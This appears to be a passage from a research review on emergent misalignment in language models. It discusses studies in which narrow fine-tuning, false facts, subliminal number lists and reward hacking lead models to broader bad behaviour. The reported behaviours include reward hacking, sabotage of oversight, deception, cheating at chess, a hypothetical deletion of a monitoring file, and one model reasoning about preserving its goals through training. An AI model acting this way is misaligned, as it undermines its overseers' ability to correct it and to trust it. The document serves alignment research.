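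We can expect this partly because a model that gives bad advice only about money has to learn both to give bad advice and to limit it to money. If all the training examples are about money, learning that limit doesn't reduce the loss. Pretraining probably also favours the general trait, because people who are reckless about one thing are often reckless about others, and a model that represents recklessness once can use that representation to predict reckless behaviour across subjects.

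Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by varying the learning rate while training a model on risky financial advice. None of their schedules produced a model with a similar loss and clearly better behaviour on other subjects.

Good behaviour also seems to spread from one subject to others. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations about health in which it was rewarded for qualities such as honesty and caution. The model did better than an otherwise similar one on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. This is less surprising than the result with insecure code, because the training rewarded general qualities, even though its subject was narrow.

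### Training against what a model believes

If training on flawed answers changes a model's general behaviour because of what the answers reveal about their author, the change should be larger when the model can tell that they are flawed. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowingly Wrong*, using false answers that contained nothing harmful. They sorted wrong solutions to school arithmetic problems into five levels, from nearly right to nonsensical. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each level and asked each copy unrelated questions. The share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. Trivia, cooking and sport showed the same pattern.

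After this training, the models gave wrong answers in conversation but still assigned higher probabilities to the right answers in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this mismatch between what a model asserts and what it still represents as true causes the misalignment.

Nonsensical solutions differ from mildly wrong ones in many other ways, so the researchers also compared two kinds of training data for the same falsehood. They used false versions of 12 recent facts. For the first kind of data, they instructed a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the falsehood was true, along with its consequences. They removed the instructions before training. The second kind caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and models trained on it generally came to believe the falsehood more.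 Among models trained on the first kind, those that still believed the true fact most strongly were the most misaligned (r = 0.96, excluding one outlier).

The result fits the idea of an inferred author quite well, since a person who says something false is lying only if they know it is false, and is otherwise just mistaken. It also connects the spread of bad behaviour to the model's grasp of the content. A model that couldn't do arithmetic couldn't tell a wrong sum from a right one, so it couldn't infer anything about the author from the wrong sum. The main uncertainty is whether differences in style explain part of the effect, since a simple program that only counts words could tell the two kinds of data apart.

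A filter for harmful text would miss nearly all of this material. Llama Guard, a safety filter, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset.

### Where content is not enough

Other experiments fit less easily with the idea that models respond only to what the examples mean. For *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web pages for the ones that most strongly activated harmful persona features in four models. They found stories about villains, domination and manipulation. They then turned these pages into answers to suitable questions and fine-tuned three of the models on the resulting pairs. The model with the highest rate of misaligned answers gave them 4.58% of the time and was incoherent 32% of the time.

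When another model used the same pages only as inspiration for new questions and answers, the rate reached 10.42%, with much less incoherence. Questions and answers inspired by random web pages gave only 3.96% in the same model, so content still mattered, but harmful content was clearly not enough without the right structure or phrasing.

Vetter and colleagues couldn't tell which of the two was missing. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions on a public website, and the answers with the most negative votes did cause broad misalignment, so human phrasing doesn't prevent it. Perhaps a bad answer to somebody's question is evidence of how its author treats people, while a page about a villain reveals little about its author, who may just be a fan. If so, Vetter and colleagues' result counts more against the idea that harmful *topics* cause misalignment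 than against the explanation based on an inferred author.

In the same chemistry experiment, training on the answers with the most positive votes also caused some misalignment, though less. The idea of an inferred author doesn't easily explain this, since good answers shouldn't suggest a bad author. Zhang and colleagues note that further training can wear away what a model learned in earlier post-training, including its safety training, and what looks like a new persona may partly be the loss of an old one.

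Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that models don't acquire a general evil persona. They used the original model's activations to measure how close each test question was to the training data. The closer the question, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be (a correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm, averaged over 12 combinations of model and dataset). Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

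Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data without changing its content. In one dataset, a question about taste in music became a request to write a function called `preferred_music_style()`, which returned the same answer. Changes like this cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. They then compared the directions in activation space that separated misaligned answers from others. Models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice had similar directions (0.77, where 1 is identical), but the medical direction was almost unrelated to the one from insecure code (−0.04).

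This affects how much we can conclude from Nadaf's findings. Nadaf reports that three separately trained models shifted in nearly the same direction, but all three were trained on bad advice, on medicine, finance and sport. Li and colleagues also found agreement among models trained on bad advice. Nadaf's persona subspace does cover code, but it comes from a model that was told who was speaking, not one trained to write insecure code. There may be one reckless persona that bad advice activates strongly and insecure code activates weakly, or several.

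Format also carries some meaning. Advice to a worried patient probably reveals more about a speaker's character than a line in a program does, even if both make the same claim. But a model that fully understood both would presumably react to that claim more consistently than these models did.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to handle personas. They had four families of models play 100 characters and answer a questionnaire about morality ten times as each. GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% of the time after training on insecure code. It also answered the same question less consistently when playing the same character.

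Training on secure code had milder versions of both effects. GPT-4o's extreme ratings rose to 48%, and the measure of consistency fell by 60% on average across the four families, compared with 75% for insecure code. So a large part of the damage comes from fine-tuning in general. The rest suggests that the model's characters have become cruder and less stable, not just that a cruel character has replaced a kind one. A shift towards a toxic persona could happen at the same time.

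### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A model can even pick up a trait from examples that have no apparent connection with it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a student model on the lists. The student became more likely to name owls as its favourite animal. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues point out in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that this worked only when teacher and student came from the same base model.

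Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether some of the numbers had a meaning, as they would if a teacher that loved cats wrote more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. They added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared. Noise should weaken learned associations, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. They conclude that the trait passes mainly through accidental connections that teacher and student have in common.

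A short calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has θ + d, where d is a small change that makes it love owls. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd, where J records how strongly each output depends on each weight. A step of gradient descent that reduces the squared difference between their outputs changes the student's weights by

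ηJᵀJd

where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and d is η|Jd|², which can't be negative. So a student that learns to imitate its teacher on any subject moves towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, and may acquire the love of owls on the way. The argument needs the two to start from the same weights, which matches what Cloud and colleagues found.

Training can also change how a student represents images it has never seen. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 53 of 56 students trained on numbers came to represent images as closer to the teacher's trait. The shift was about as large when the teacher hated owls as when it loved them, so the student does not simply pick up the teacher's attitude. The transfer still has some structure. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up traits similar to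 the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than they pick up the teacher's own trait.

The effect can be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it appeared only with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them, and disappeared when training changed all the weights. It also depended on the opening instruction. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the instruction used in its training, but in 20% when the instruction called it ChatGPT.

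Subliminal learning shows that narrow training can change a model's general behaviour even when the model grasps nothing relevant in the examples. But it probably doesn't explain emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues induced emergent misalignment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models by training them on harmful answers written by Claude, and transfer through accidental connections should fail between such different models. Wang and colleagues induced it with rewards, and Zhang and colleagues with human-written answers, so neither group used a teacher model.

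### Is a shifted persona a motive?

Most of these studies count harmful answers to open questions. A model whose answers express a wish to rule the world may have no disposition to act on it. Some of Wang and colleagues' misaligned models sounded like comic villains, and the features behind them included satire, which looks more like a style of speaking than a motive.

A model can also behave badly while sounding harmless. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it gave no misaligned answers on their main test. But it deceived people more often and did more to sabotage oversight, which a test based on conversation would have missed.

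*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 study from Anthropic, gives stronger evidence about behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is marked. They then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its own models. The model learned to cheat, and it began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and attempt sabotage when it worked as a coding agent. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.

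MacDiarmid and colleagues prevented the spread by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but it didn't become misaligned elsewhere. The security course example showed the same pattern in the model's answers rather than its actions. Cheating with permission isn't evidence of a bad character, so this result suggests that the sabotage, too, came from a shift in the kind of agent the model was acting as.

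A disposition to sabotage across different tasks comes close to a general motive, but it is unclear whether the model is trying to bring something about. Dubiński and colleagues distinguish between reward seekers and schemers. A *reward seeker* cheats where there is a score to gain and otherwise behaves well. A *schemer* may also behave well much of the time, but it cares about what happens after the present task. Only a schemer has a reason to give up some reward now for a later outcome.

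A chess experiment shows how hard it is to infer a goal from an action. Researchers trained student models on lists of numbers from a teacher model that cheated at chess, then had the students play a chess engine too strong to beat honestly. The students tried to tamper with the game in 58.3% of matches, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The training made them much more likely to cheat, but they may have had no goal beyond winning, which the task already called for.

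*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, published by the safety laboratory Apollo Research in October 2026, reported behaviour closer to scheming. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions in training would affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Omohundro predicted that systems would protect their aims in this way, and here the aim appears to have come from a well-meaning character, not a toxic one. The behaviour was rare, however, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produces its actions.

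Researchers can tell a goal from a style by changing what an action achieves but not how it looks. Suppose a misaligned model is told to tidy a folder and deletes a file that a monitoring program needs.

| Change to the task | If deleting files is part of a reckless style | If the model aims to escape monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| The monitoring program no longer uses the file | It deletes the file about as often | It has no reason to delete the file |
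| The file is locked, but another command would stop the program | It moves on to something else | It tends to use the other command |
| Someone else has already switched off the monitoring | It deletes the file about as often | It has no reason to delete the file |
| Deleting the file lowers its score | It stops if training has made the score matter more | It accepts some loss |

The model would have to understand each change, so a failure to adjust might reflect poor understanding rather than the lack of a goal. Researchers would also need to repeat the test in unrelated settings, such as hospital records or company accounts, before calling the motive general.

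Some existing evidence bears on this indirectly. Harmful answers in Li and colleagues' models faded as questions moved away from the training data, as one would expect of a habit, whereas a general motive should appear wherever it is useful. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove almost all the misalignment that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o, so the change seems to have been shallow. It is uncertain how shallow, because *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found in its own experiments that such rapid recovery was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again.

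Neither finding rules out goals in models like MacDiarmid and colleagues', which were trained by rewarding their actions. Nadaf's experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because it scored only written answers. A further experiment could add the persona subspace to a model that can delete files and run commands, then make the changes listed in the table. This would show whether the subspace affects what the model tries to achieve or only how it talks.
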